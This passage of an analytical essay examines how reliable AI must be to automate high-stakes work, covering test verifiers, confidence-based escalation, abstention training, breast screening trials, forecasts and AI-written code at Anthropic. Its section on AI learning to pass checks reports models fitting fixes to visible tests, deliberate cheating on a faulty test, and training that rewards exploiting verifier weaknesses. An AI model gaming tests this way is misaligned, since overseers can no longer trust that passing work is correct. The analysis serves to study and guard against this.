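The false-accept rate also depends on which model wrote the program. Iyengar compared 17 models on short programming tasks, using a much larger set of tests to check which programs were correct. The ordinary tests passed 1.5 percent of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31 percent of those by GPT-4o. A likely reason is that a strong model's remaining mistakes are subtle and simple tests don't cover them.

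A strong model's accepted programs are still more likely to be right, as Stroebl and colleagues found, because a strong model writes fewer wrong programs. If the weak model is right 10 percent of the time and the strong one 90 percent, the formula gives 88 percent for the weak model's accepted programs and 97 percent for the strong one's. But the same tests that could add up to 1.8 nines to the weak model's work add only about half a nine to the strong one's. A firm that upgrades its AI should therefore measure again how well its tests catch wrong programs.

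Adding tests can lower *f*, but it can also make the verifier reject correct work. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified by creating plausible wrong solutions and writing tests to catch them. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that the new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 solutions that had passed before. But before that, the researchers had to revise or remove new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests depended on quirks of the official solution.

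Professionally maintained benchmarks have both faults. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, are broken. Some tests require details that the instructions never mention, and others pass incomplete work.

### Rules, simulations and AI judges

Some checks only detect things that must never happen. Wu and colleagues describe one that rejects any software fix that causes a crash or a memory error. It can run without the correct result, and it caught 321 of 427 wrong fixes, a false-accept rate of 25 percent. Business rules work similarly. For example, a rule that no refund may exceed the original payment blocks refunds that are too large, but not a refund sent to the wrong customer.

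A simulation can check how a design or plan would behave before anyone uses it, but it can reveal only problems that its makers included. For example, a driving simulator without temporary lane closures could not have shown that Waymo's cars would enter them.

An AI judge can assess almost anything, including work for which nobody can write a test, but it may be a poor verifier. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight AI judges on answers to mathematics problems. A judge picked at random accepted 93 percent of the right answers and 51 percent of the wrong ones. Taking the majority verdict of nine calls raised the acceptance of wrong answers to 53 percent, because a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On difficult science questions, taking the majority verdict of nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter.

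| Verifier | Wrong outputs accepted | Most nines it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tests, programs by Vicuna-7B | 1.5% | 1.8 |
| Crash and memory checks, software fixes | 25% | 0.6 |
| Ordinary tests, programs by GPT-4o | 31% | 0.5 |
| One AI judge, mathematics answers | 51% | 0.3 |

These models are old, and current judges probably catch more of the same mistakes. But some of the mistakes they now have to catch are harder to spot, and different models still tend to make the same errors.

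### When the AI learns to pass the check

So far, *f* has described wrong outputs that pass a check by luck. It can rise when an AI sees the check's results and adjusts its work until the work passes. In an experiment on 449 software problems, Wu and colleagues had models fix code and used AI-written tests to check the fixes. Of the fixes that passed, 22 percent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 33 percent of GPT-4o's failed hidden tests.

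The models then revised their work in response to the visible tests. The number of fixes that passed those tests rose by 22 for each model, but the number that passed them and failed the hidden tests rose by 14 for Claude and 13 for GPT-4o. About 60 percent of the apparent improvement was therefore false. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because revising a program until it passes a few tests can fit it to those tests rather than to the task.

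Deliberate cheating also happens, as in Vaid's experiments with a faulty test. Stroebl and colleagues warn that training can make this worse, because a model rewarded by an imperfect verifier may learn to exploit the verifier's weaknesses. Wu and colleagues cite an early example of a badly protected check. Researchers used software to repair the program that runs PHP code, and the repaired program was then used to help judge its own tests.

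A firm can reduce the risk by keeping some tests hidden until the AI has finished and by preventing the AI from editing the tests or the program that runs them. Hidden tests lose their value if the AI can try again after each failure, because it can learn even from a bare "fail". This is another reason to limit retries.

### High-stakes work with and without good checks

Stroebl and colleagues listed 20 papers that used verifiers with language models. Eight of the papers used a verifier that never accepts a wrong output, and all eight verifiers were proof checkers for mathematics. Stroebl's team described such verifiers as "not available for most domains".

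Good checks exist where someone can state precisely what makes an output correct and a computer can test the output before it takes effect. Some high-stakes work meets both conditions. Engineers can prove that a cryptographic program or part of a computer chip meets its specification, though the specification may be wrong, just as a formal theorem may be. A company can match a payment to an order and a delivery record, and a bank that moves its accounts to a new system can compare every balance before and after. An AI with one nine of reliability, or less, may be good enough for such work.

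Medical diagnosis, legal advice and lending mostly lack such checks, since errors may go unnoticed for years or forever. Experts may also disagree about the right answer. This happens even in software. In a study that Wu and colleagues cite, reviewers inspected 77 suspicious fixes and judged 22 wrong and four right, but could not decide about the other 51.

Many jobs include both work that software can check and work that it cannot. Pharmacy software can reject a tenfold overdose or a dangerous combination of drugs, so an AI that prescribes needs fewer nines on those errors. But the software cannot detect that a drug prescribed at a normal dose is for an illness the patient does not have, so the AI needs as many nines on that error as it would with no check.

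## Automating the easy cases and escalating the rest

Even when no automatic check can catch an AI's errors, a firm may be able to predict which cases the AI is likely to get wrong. It can then automate the cases where the AI's confidence is high and escalate the rest to a person, much as Waymo's cars request advice from a remote agent when their software's confidence is low. The AI needs to be highly reliable only on the cases it handles.

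### The risk–coverage curve

Coverage is the share of cases a system handles itself, and risk is the error rate among those cases. Suppose an AI decides 10,000 insurance claims and gets 95 percent of them right, so it makes 500 errors. The firm sorts the claims by the AI's confidence and finds that the most confident 70 percent contain only 35 of the errors. If it automates those 7,000 claims and gives the other 3,000 to its staff, coverage is 70 percent and risk is 0.5 percent. The automated work has 2.3 nines of reliability, compared with 1.3 for the AI on all the claims. The staff get the harder claims, on which the AI would have been wrong 15.5 percent of the time.

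A risk–coverage curve plots the risk at every level of coverage. The table extends the example with invented figures and compares the example's AI with one whose confidence does not help predict whether its answers are right.

| Coverage | Errors, informative confidence | Risk | Errors, uninformative confidence | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 500 | 5% | 500 | 5% |
| 90% | 225 | 2.5% | 450 | 5% |
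| 70% | 35 | 0.5% | 350 | 5% |
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% | 250 | 5% |

An AI that reported 95 percent confidence for every claim could be perfectly calibrated even though its confidence was uninformative. The improvement in the left half of the table comes entirely from discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference in an experiment where the language model Qwen3-14B answered 2,000 trivia questions and then judged whether each answer was true. The system released an answer only if the resulting confidence exceeded a threshold of 65 percent in one test and 85 percent in the other. The table averages the coverage and pools the errors from the two tests. A discrimination score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

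| Confidence score | Discrimination | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.779 | 71.0% | 35.7% |
| Original, calibrated | 0.779 | 20.2% | 23.0% |
| Learned selector, calibrated | 0.852 | 30.9% | 14.5% |

Calibration corrected the model's overconfidence, so the same thresholds let fewer answers through, but it did not change the order of the answers. To improve the order, the researchers trained a selector on 8,000 of the model's answers, each marked right or wrong. The selector let the system answer more questions with fewer errors. Using the same 8,000 marked answers only to rescale the original score made almost no difference. Even with the selector, the released answers fell short of one nine.

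### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, worked out when a system should decline a case. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) treats this option to decline as the classical foundation for research on abstention. If an AI has a chance *e* of getting a case wrong and an error costs *L*, using its answer costs *eL* on average. Escalating the case costs *E*. The AI should therefore answer only when

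*e* < *E*/*L*

If a person charges $50 per claim and an error costs $2,500, the limit is 2 percent. In the example, raising coverage from 50 to 70 percent adds 2,000 claims with 30 errors, an error rate of 1.5 percent. Going from 70 to 90 percent adds another 2,000 claims with 190 errors, or 9.5 percent. The firm should therefore stop at 70 percent, where escalations and errors cost it $237,500 in total, compared with $262,500 at 50 percent and $612,500 at 90 percent.

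The limit applies to the risk of error in each case, so a low average can mislead. If an error costs $5,000, the limit is 1 percent. Automating 70 percent of claims gives an average error rate of only 0.5 percent, but the firm should stop at 50 percent because the system would get 1.5 percent of the next 2,000 claims wrong.

This form of Chow's rule assumes that the person who receives the case makes no mistakes. If that person has a chance *h* of getting it wrong, the limit becomes *h* + *E*/*L*. As errors become more harmful, this limit falls toward the human error rate, as in the break-even formula.

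### Choosing which cases to escalate

The simplest method is a confidence threshold. The system scores each of its answers and escalates the case if the score is too low. The score may be the probability the model gave to the words of its answer, or the model's own judgment of whether the answer is right. It can also come from sampling several answers and measuring how closely their meanings agree, or from a probe, a small classifier that predicts errors from the model's internal activity. The firm tries different thresholds on past cases with known answers and keeps the one with the highest coverage that meets its limit on risk. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) calls this choice the central calibration problem.

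A threshold can do well on past cases by luck. Conformal risk control adds a margin for this:

1. The firm collects *n* past cases with known answers that nobody used to train the system.
2. At each threshold, it counts the cases *k* that the system would have answered wrongly.
3. It picks the lowest threshold at which (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1), and the same fraction at every higher threshold, is within its limit.

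The chance that the system answers the next case wrongly is then no higher than the limit, averaged over the samples of past cases the firm might have drawn. With 35 wrong answers in 10,000 past cases, the firm can guarantee a limit of 0.36 percent. To guarantee 0.1 percent, it needs at least 999 past cases, even if the system answered none of them wrongly. The rule of three requires about 3,000 because it gives 95 percent confidence that one particular system meets the limit, which is a stronger claim than an average.

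The guarantee covers wrong answers as a share of all cases. As Terven and colleagues point out, this differs from the error rate among released answers. A system that answers 35 of 10,000 claims wrongly has a 0.35 percent rate whether it answered 7,000 claims or only 100. If it answered 100, though, 35 percent of its answers are wrong. The guarantee is also an average over every kind of case, so the error rate on a rare kind of claim could be much higher.

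It also requires past and future cases to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change the statistics. In practice, future cases have to resemble past ones. A new insurance product can break this assumption, and so can fraudsters who learn which claims the AI approves.

Learning to defer also accounts for how accurate the person receiving the case would be. If the AI and a person would each misread a smudged form 30 percent of the time, a simple confidence threshold would still escalate it, which costs $50 and prevents no errors on average. If the AI would get another form wrong 5 percent of the time and a person 1 percent, and an error costs $5,000, escalating the form prevents $200 of expected losses. The developer trains the system on cases that both the AI and people have decided, so that it learns where people do better. Those records are expensive to collect,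 and they go out of date when the staff or the AI changes.

### How well language models know when to stop

Declining some questions can make a model much more reliable, but the gain depends on the questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, trained small models to answer more accurately and then used a probe to decide which answers to release. The table gives some of their results for Qwen3-8B on two sets of factual questions.

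| Question set | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 78% | 14.2% |
| TriviaQA | 60% | 5.8% |
| TriviaQA | 46% | 3.1% |
| Natural Questions | 50% | 33.3% |
| Natural Questions | 17% | 19.2% |

On TriviaQA, the model reached 1.5 nines by declining just over half the questions. On Natural Questions, it declined five in six and still fell short of one nine.

The quality of the confidence score also matters. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), a model with seven billion parameters answered science questions. When its score was the average probability of the words in an answer, it could answer only 0.9 percent of the questions at a risk of 10 percent. When it judged its own answers instead, it could answer 46.3 percent at the same risk. The same change helped much less on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, where risk at 80 percent coverage fell from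 44.4 to 39.5 percent. A model that has learned a misconception may well repeat it when it checks its answer.

The best current models also differ in how often they decline to answer. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, asks them hard factual questions about business, law, health and other subjects. In its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 got 68 percent of all questions right, the highest share of any model. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 46, so it got about 22 percent wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, and its published rates imply that it got about 59 percent right and 5 percent wrong. If partly correct answers are left out, Fable answered about 90 percent of the questions and got 24 percent of those wrong, while Carbon answered 63 percent and got 7 percent of those wrong.

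These figures don't show which model is better at recognising its errors, because a fair comparison requires equal coverage, as Zhang and colleagues argue. Fable might also reach a risk of 7 percent if it gave only its most confident 63 percent of answers. The evidence is more mixed for agents that carry out whole tasks. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models' confidence better distinguished successes from failures on only one of their two benchmarks.

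### Rewarding models for admitting uncertainty

If training rewards right answers and treats "I don't know" the same as a wrong one, guessing is always the better strategy. *KARL* (2026) found that such rewards made a model more accurate but eliminated abstention. The usual remedy is to give one point for a right answer, take away *λ* points for a wrong one, and give nothing for abstaining. A model that is right with probability *p* then gains by answering only when *p* is above *λ*/(1 + *λ*), which is Chow's rule in another form. A penalty of 9 points makes answering worthwhile only above 90 percent confidence, and a penalty of 999 points raises that threshold to 99.9 percent.

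Experiments with such rewards have had conflicting results. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining cut wrong answers without much loss of performance, especially in larger models. But in *KARL*'s experiments, models given one point for a right answer and minus one for a wrong one often ended up abstaining on every question.

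*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why models trained to abstain can stop answering. If a model would lose points on average by answering everything, training makes it more likely to abstain, even on questions it can answer. Once it rarely answers, it gets little feedback that could reverse the change. Its average reward rises towards zero, so the training seems to be working. Within ten training steps, small models in the paper's tests stopped answering questions they could still solve. When answers become rare, a common way of rescaling rewards also cancels the effect of the chosen penalty for wrong answers. A penalty of 4.5 should set the confidence threshold for answering at 82 percent, but training moves it to 50 percent.

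Che and colleagues recommend training the model to answer every question and report its confidence accurately, then applying a confidence threshold only once the model is deployed. Zhang and colleagues' results also favour keeping the threshold outside the model. They compared their method with TruthRL, which trains a model to abstain. About 84 percent of the questions the TruthRL model declined were ones the original model had got wrong, and the best confidence score did at least as well without such training. The TruthRL model had a lower error rate than the original because it gave better answers. When Zhang's team trained a model for accuracy alone and added a probe, its error rate was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than the TruthRL model's when both answered the same share of questions.

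A separate threshold is also easier to adjust, because the firm can raise it the same day if errors become more expensive. Retraining TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining changed its coverage by less than five percentage points in eight of nine comparisons. All these experiments used models much smaller than the best current ones, and most of the answers were short facts, so the results may not apply to long documents or agents' actions.

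### Reading cheques in the 1990s

Banks were automating the easy cases long before language models. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) described a neural network system that read the amounts on cheques. Banks considered such a system worth buying if it could read half the cheques with less than 1 percent error and pass the rest to people. On 646 machine-printed business cheques, the system read 82 percent correctly, misread 1 percent and rejected 17 percent. At the same error rate, its predecessor had read 68 percent correctly and rejected 31 percent.

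About 1.2 percent of the amounts the new system accepted were wrong, so it had only 1.9 nines of reliability, but by 1998 it was reading several million cheques a day. It made about as many errors as its predecessor and left people roughly half as many cheques to read. When a firm holds risk steady in this way, better AI raises coverage, and automation spreads gradually through a job before the system gains another nine of reliability.

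Reading cheques is unusually well suited to this approach because each amount has one right answer and a bank can usually reverse a wrong payment. The banks' requirement also applied to cheques as a whole. A bank that lost far more from misreading large amounts could send every large cheque to a person.

### AI triage in breast screening

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested a similar idea in breast cancer screening, where errors can be fatal. It randomly assigned 105,934 women either to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to AI-supported screening. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the results on cancers found at screening. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read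 those scored 10, which made up 7.2 percent of the total. The AI also marked suspicious areas on images with scores of 8 or more.

| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
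| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI, radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings and found 29 percent more cancers. Finding more cancers is not necessarily a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after screening has missed them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) found 12 percent fewer of these in the AI group. The difference could be due to chance, since the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. But the result met the trial's requirement that the rate be shown to be no more than 20 percent higher. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was significantly higher with AI.

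MASAI is strong evidence that AI can direct scarce human attention to the cases that need it. It did not test automation, because a radiologist read every examination and made the final decision. It also can't separate the effect of sorting the examinations from the effect of marking suspicious areas. Radiologists were still needed to reject false alarms. Hernström and colleagues report that radiologists recalled only 38.9 percent of the women whose examinations the AI flagged as the riskiest 1.2 percent.

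A hospital that let the AI clear every examination below the top score, without anyone reading them, would miss some cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* examined past mammograms and found that the version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1 percent of the cancers found at screening, and that a newer version gave it to 93.5 percent. Both versions gave the top score to only about 45 percent of interval cancers, though some of these may not yet have been visible.

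### Confident errors and changing cases

Escalation cannot remove errors that the AI makes with full confidence. Suppose ten of the AI's most confident answers on the 10,000 insurance claims are wrong. If the firm automates 7,000 claims, the error rate among them is at least 0.14 percent. If it automates only 2,000, the rate rises to at least 0.5 percent, because the same ten errors are now among fewer claims. Sampling several answers to each claim won't expose these errors if the AI makes the same mistake every time.

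When the incoming cases change, the AI can make many confident errors at once. Suppose hospitals introduce a new billing form that appears in 2 percent of the automated claims, and the AI misreads half of those claims while remaining as confident as before. The error rate on automated claims triples from 0.5 to 1.5 percent.

Terven and colleagues applied the selector and calibration they had developed on TriviaQA to a different set of questions. Even when the system required 85 percent confidence, 33.8 percent of the answers it released were marked wrong. Across both thresholds tested, the system would have scored better by declining every question. The automatic grading rejected some valid answers, but correcting the cases that a person reviewed did not show that answering was better than declining.

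A firm can check for such changes by having people decide a random sample of the cases the AI was confident about, without seeing its answers. A sample of 350 claims is enough to detect a jump in the error rate to several percent, but confirming three nines would take so many claims that the cases could change again before the check was finished.

### What is left for the staff

Automating 70 percent of cases saves less than 70 percent of the labour if those cases take less work than the rest. Claims cost an average of $50 each to decide by hand, but suppose the 7,000 easy ones cost $20 each and the 3,000 hard ones $120. Automating the easy ones saves $140,000 of a $500,000 wage bill, or 28 percent. If the AI costs $1 for each of the 10,000 claims, the net saving is 26 percent. The saving would shrink further if staff had to work out what the AI had already done with a case.

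Escalations may also arrive all at once. Every copy of an AI can have trouble with the same new form, so a team large enough for 3,000 hard claims might receive 6,000. The firm then has to pay for spare staff, let customers wait, or lower the confidence threshold just when the AI is least reliable.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder, because operators lose practice and know less about what is going on. New staff may be affected most, since they usually learn on easy cases. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 percent before the introduction to 22.4 percent afterwards.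 This suggests that skills can decline, but the study did not randomly assign patients, so other changes may have contributed. It also does not measure the effect of escalation, because the AI assisted with examinations instead of taking over the easy ones.

Escalation may make it easier for staff to stay alert, however. A person who reviews everything a good AI does rarely sees an error, while in the insurance example the AI would be wrong on 15.5 percent of escalated claims. Staff can also avoid being swayed by the AI if they decide before seeing its answer. In MASAI, radiologists had to finish reading an image before they turned on the AI's marks, although they could see its risk score from the start. Some easy cases would help staff keep in practice, and these could come from the random sample used to look for confident errors.

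In work with many steps, even a low escalation rate can involve people in most cases. If each step has an independent 5 percent chance of being escalated, 40 percent of ten-step tasks will need a person at least once. Pal and Bhattacharya applied an escalation rule to a company's purchase records. The rule escalated decisions when past examples were scarce, the next step was hard to predict, or a lot of money was involved. At one setting, 72.2 percent of steps needed no person, but only 49.6 percent of purchases were completed without one. At a stricter setting, the figures were 53.3 and 7.1 percent.

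They also simulated a simple agent that always chose the most common next step in the past records. At the looser setting, it escalated 2.26 decisions per purchase, and in half the purchases at least one of the decisions it made itself differed from what the company had done. A modern language model would probably do better, and a different decision is not always wrong. Thirty-three kinds of situation accounted for only 13.4 percent of decisions but came up in 69.1 percent of purchases. Most involved creating an order or recording the arrival of goods or an invoice. An agent that handled these situations reliably would free far more purchases from human involvement than their share of decisions suggests.

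## Forecasts based on the argument and what has happened since

If reliability decides when AI can automate high-stakes work, forecasters who take it into account should be more accurate than those who ignore it. Most of the dates forecasters have published are still in the future, but some of their claims about programming can already be checked. Programming is also a good test of the argument because Karpathy named production code as work that needs the nines.

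### Karpathy's decade of agents

In October 2025 Karpathy told Patel that it would be about a decade before people could use an agent as they would an employee or intern. He was reacting to talk of a "year of agents", which he considered far too optimistic.

The nines argument was only part of his reasoning. He mostly pointed to abilities that agents lacked, such as using a computer competently and remembering what someone had told them. He estimated by intuition that closing these gaps would take ten years, drawing on 15 years of watching how AI predictions turned out. He brought up the march of nines later in the interview, as another reason to expect slow progress. If agents stay out of high-stakes work until 2035 because they still lack some ability, his forecast will have come true without supporting the nines argument.

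Karpathy soon changed his mind about programming. In February 2026 he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", in a post that Willison (2026) quotes. He credited better quality and more persistence on long tasks, but gave no failure rate. The change was narrower than the complete reversal The Decoder described, because he was already using coding agents every day in October and his February post was only about programming. Dubach reports in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* that Karpathy said later in 2026 he was "becoming a bottleneck", because he still had to decide what was worth building and direct the agents.

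He also made a more specific prediction about call centres, where he thought the work was simple and repetitive enough to automate early. He expected AI to handle about 80 percent of the volume and pass the rest to people, who would each supervise about five AIs. He thought some companies would pull back after a year or two and rehire. Klarna's experience looks much like this, but it had started rehiring five months before the interview, so it doesn't count as a successful forecast.

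### Slow adoption in safety-critical work

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the use of AI in safety-critical work lags decades behind what the technology can do. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products, and adopting those products. They say adoption is slowest because institutions and regulators take time to change. They expect transformative effects "on the timescale of decades" (quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*).

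This forecast goes further than the nines argument. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, an AI that matched human reliability tomorrow would still spread slowly through hospitals and power companies. Slow adoption so far fits both views, so it can't show whether unreliability or institutions are the main obstacle.

A forecast measured in decades is also hard to check after a year and a half. In September 2025 a post in the pair's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, argued that readers should not change their minds just because one model, GPT-5, had disappointed them. By the same reasoning, one impressive model should not count against the forecast, but widespread unattended use of AI in medicine within a few years would. The history of self-driving cars counts slightly against their forecast, since Waymo went from a convincing demonstration to a large public service in little more than a decade.

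### Forecasts that give reliability little weight

In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, a period that has only just begun. It meant systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work on their own for days or weeks. The description does not include an error rate, so an AI could fit most of it and still be too unreliable for unattended high-stakes work.

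The AI Futures Project forecasts a milestone it calls the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had concluded that METR's time horizons were doubling about every four months rather than every five and a half. Kokotajlo had also been impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and he lowered the 80 percent horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

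An AI with an 80 percent horizon of one year would fail one year-long project in five, but it would be much more reliable on short tasks. On METR's curve, if the 50 percent horizon is six times the 80 percent one, as it roughly is for recent models, the AI would succeed 99 percent of the time on tasks of about four working days and 99.9 percent of the time on tasks of about an hour and a half. Nobody has measured that end of the curve, but a forecast of very long horizons implies some nines of reliability on shorter work.

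By summer 2026 the AI Futures Project preferred a different measure, coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2 and guessed that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. In the simplest version of the model, the uplift minus one doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2028.

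Common errors push the forecast date back, because programmers gain less from an AI when they spend hours correcting its code. Rare disasters hardly change the date. An agent that made a team 20 times as fast but leaked customers' data once a year would still have an uplift of about 20. A company under competitive pressure might prefer that agent to its engineers, so AI could reach the milestone without being reliable enough to run a hospital's software unattended.

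The date also depends on assumptions that have little to do with reliability. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing one parameter in the AI Futures Project's earlier model could move the predicted date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The parameter controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. The 99 percent in METR's title is the share of research work that AI does, not its success rate. The AI Futures Project has also clarified that its dates assume development goes as fast as is technically possible, so they leave out any delay from regulation.

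### When AI would write 90 percent of the code

In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within a year. Seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that AI had not reached 90 percent even at Anthropic. At about the same time, Amodei said the 90 percent figure was "absolutely true" at Anthropic and some of its customers, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*.

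In January, Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, put AI's share of the code written across Anthropic at "pretty much 100%". In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave a lower figure, more than 80 percent of the code merged into its codebase as of May. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, reported that the company's stock market prospectus later put Claude's share of code contributions in September at over 90 percent.

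If the May and September figures count the same thing, Anthropic passed 90 percent 14 to 18 months after Amodei's forecast, and most other companies will have passed it later. He was too optimistic by about a year but right about the direction. Someone who expected AI not to write production code until it was several nines more reliable would have been further off. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) confirms that this was production code, reporting that in August Claude was writing a "large majority" of what Anthropic merged into its production codebases.

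The share of code that AI writes is larger than the share of the work it does. If AI did 90 percent of a research team's work instantly, the team would be ten times as fast. In the same August report, Anthropic judged that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast, which implies that AI was saving less than half of the time the research takes. Some of that time is spent waiting for computers to run experiments. By November the company expected a drastic acceleration soon, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026).

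iProfesional's *Claude ya realiza el 26% de las tareas de Anthropic* (2026) gives another measure. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude took part in more than 90 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, but led only 26 percent of it. ABC Color's *Claude ya realiza el 26 % del trabajo para crear nuevos modelos* (2026) reported that Claude did the 26 percent by itself, up from zero in February. In fact people supervised that work too, so none of it is automation in the strict sense.

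### How good the code is

By May 2026, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, even though it was not yet highly reliable. On the most open-ended programming tasks, it succeeded without correction 76 percent of the time that month, up from 26 percent six months earlier, as judged by another copy of Claude. A success rate of 76 percent is only 0.6 nines. Success rates on routine tasks were presumably higher, and they matter more for the overall rate.

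The company has published less about defects. Many, though not all, of its staff thought that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. They were judging how easily another engineer could understand and build on the code, which doesn't show how often it fails.

There is some evidence that AI can also make software more reliable. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service a thousandfold, adding three nines for that class. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Such bugs stay in software for years because nobody has time to fix them, so cheap labour can add nines even if people have to check each fix.

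AI can also shorten failures. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude found the cause and confirmed a fix in about two hours, where an engineer would normally have needed two or three days. If outages happen ten times as often but each lasts a tenth as long, total downtime stays the same, so quick repair can make up for about one nine in an online service. Quick repair doesn't help when a single moment of failure does the damage, as in the data leak that Karpathy described.

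In March 2026 a routine update to Anthropic's Claude Code accidentally included a debugging file that exposed about 500,000 lines of the product's source code, the second such leak in just over a year, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). Axios does not attribute the mistake to AI, and people make this kind of mistake too, but the leak shows that a company with plenty of automated checks can still publish something it can't take back.

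Evidence from other companies is mixed. Google's DORA survey of nearly 5,000 technology workers in 2025 found that teams using more AI delivered software faster but had less stable releases. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, found that same year that developers on teams with high AI use merged 98 percent more changes, but reviews took 91 percent longer and there were 9 percent more bugs per developer. Taken at face value, those figures mean about 45 percent fewer bugs per change, so the code looks worse per developer but better per change. Neither comparison was an experiment, and both predate the agents that changed Karpathy's mind.

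### Who supplies the missing nines

One explanation for Anthropic's experience is that it reorganised programming around checks. If tests and automated review catch most mistakes and engineers can quickly undo the rest, an agent with less than one nine of reliability on hard tasks can still write most of the code. The other is that engineers still provide the missing reliability by directing, correcting and approving the agent's work. In that case, AI is assisting engineers on an enormous scale, and the code it writes is weak evidence of when it could work unattended.

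Anthropic's description fits the second explanation better. According to the prospectus, as quoted by Montoro, engineers increasingly "direct and review" Claude's work. The prospectus does not define a contribution or state how much code reaches production without human changes. Amodei has said that a company where Claude writes 90 percent of the code usually needs just as many engineers, and TechSpot reports that Anthropic's finance chief said the company had hired many more people. The engineers must therefore still be doing something valuable, though it may be choosing what to build more than finding mistakes.

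The volume of code favours the first. Merged code had risen eightfold by the second quarter of 2026, and in the third quarter the average Anthropic engineer contributed over 45 times as much per day as in 2024. A few engineers who run many agents may have pulled up the average. But if a colleague needed 20 minutes to read an engineer's daily output in 2024, reading eight times as much would take two hours and 40 minutes, and reading 45 times as much would take 15 hours. Cherny submitted 27 changes in one day, which would leave about 18 minutes for each in an eight-hour day, including the time to give the instructions.

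People can't be reading most of this code as closely as they used to, so automated checks must be doing much of the reviewing. At Anthropic, a Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it can merge. In a test on past changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Catching a third of the remaining bugs adds only about 0.2 nines. Anthropic credits the code in that test to its engineers, and Claude may find fewer mistakes in its own code, since models tend to share blind spots.

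Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with what Claude writes. One employee described days when everything breaks for no apparent reason, and added, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Requiring an engineer to approve every change is a weak check if the engineer no longer understands the code.

Both explanations are probably right about different parts of the work. Routine changes seem to pass with little human attention, while people still set the goals and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic could show how far automation has gone by calculating, from its own records, the share of changes that take effect without human approval and how often those changes cause incidents compared with the rest. It would also help to know how much of the code is high-stakes, since Claude also writes exploratory tools and fixes old problems that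 people would never have got round to.

### Radiology, liability and licensing

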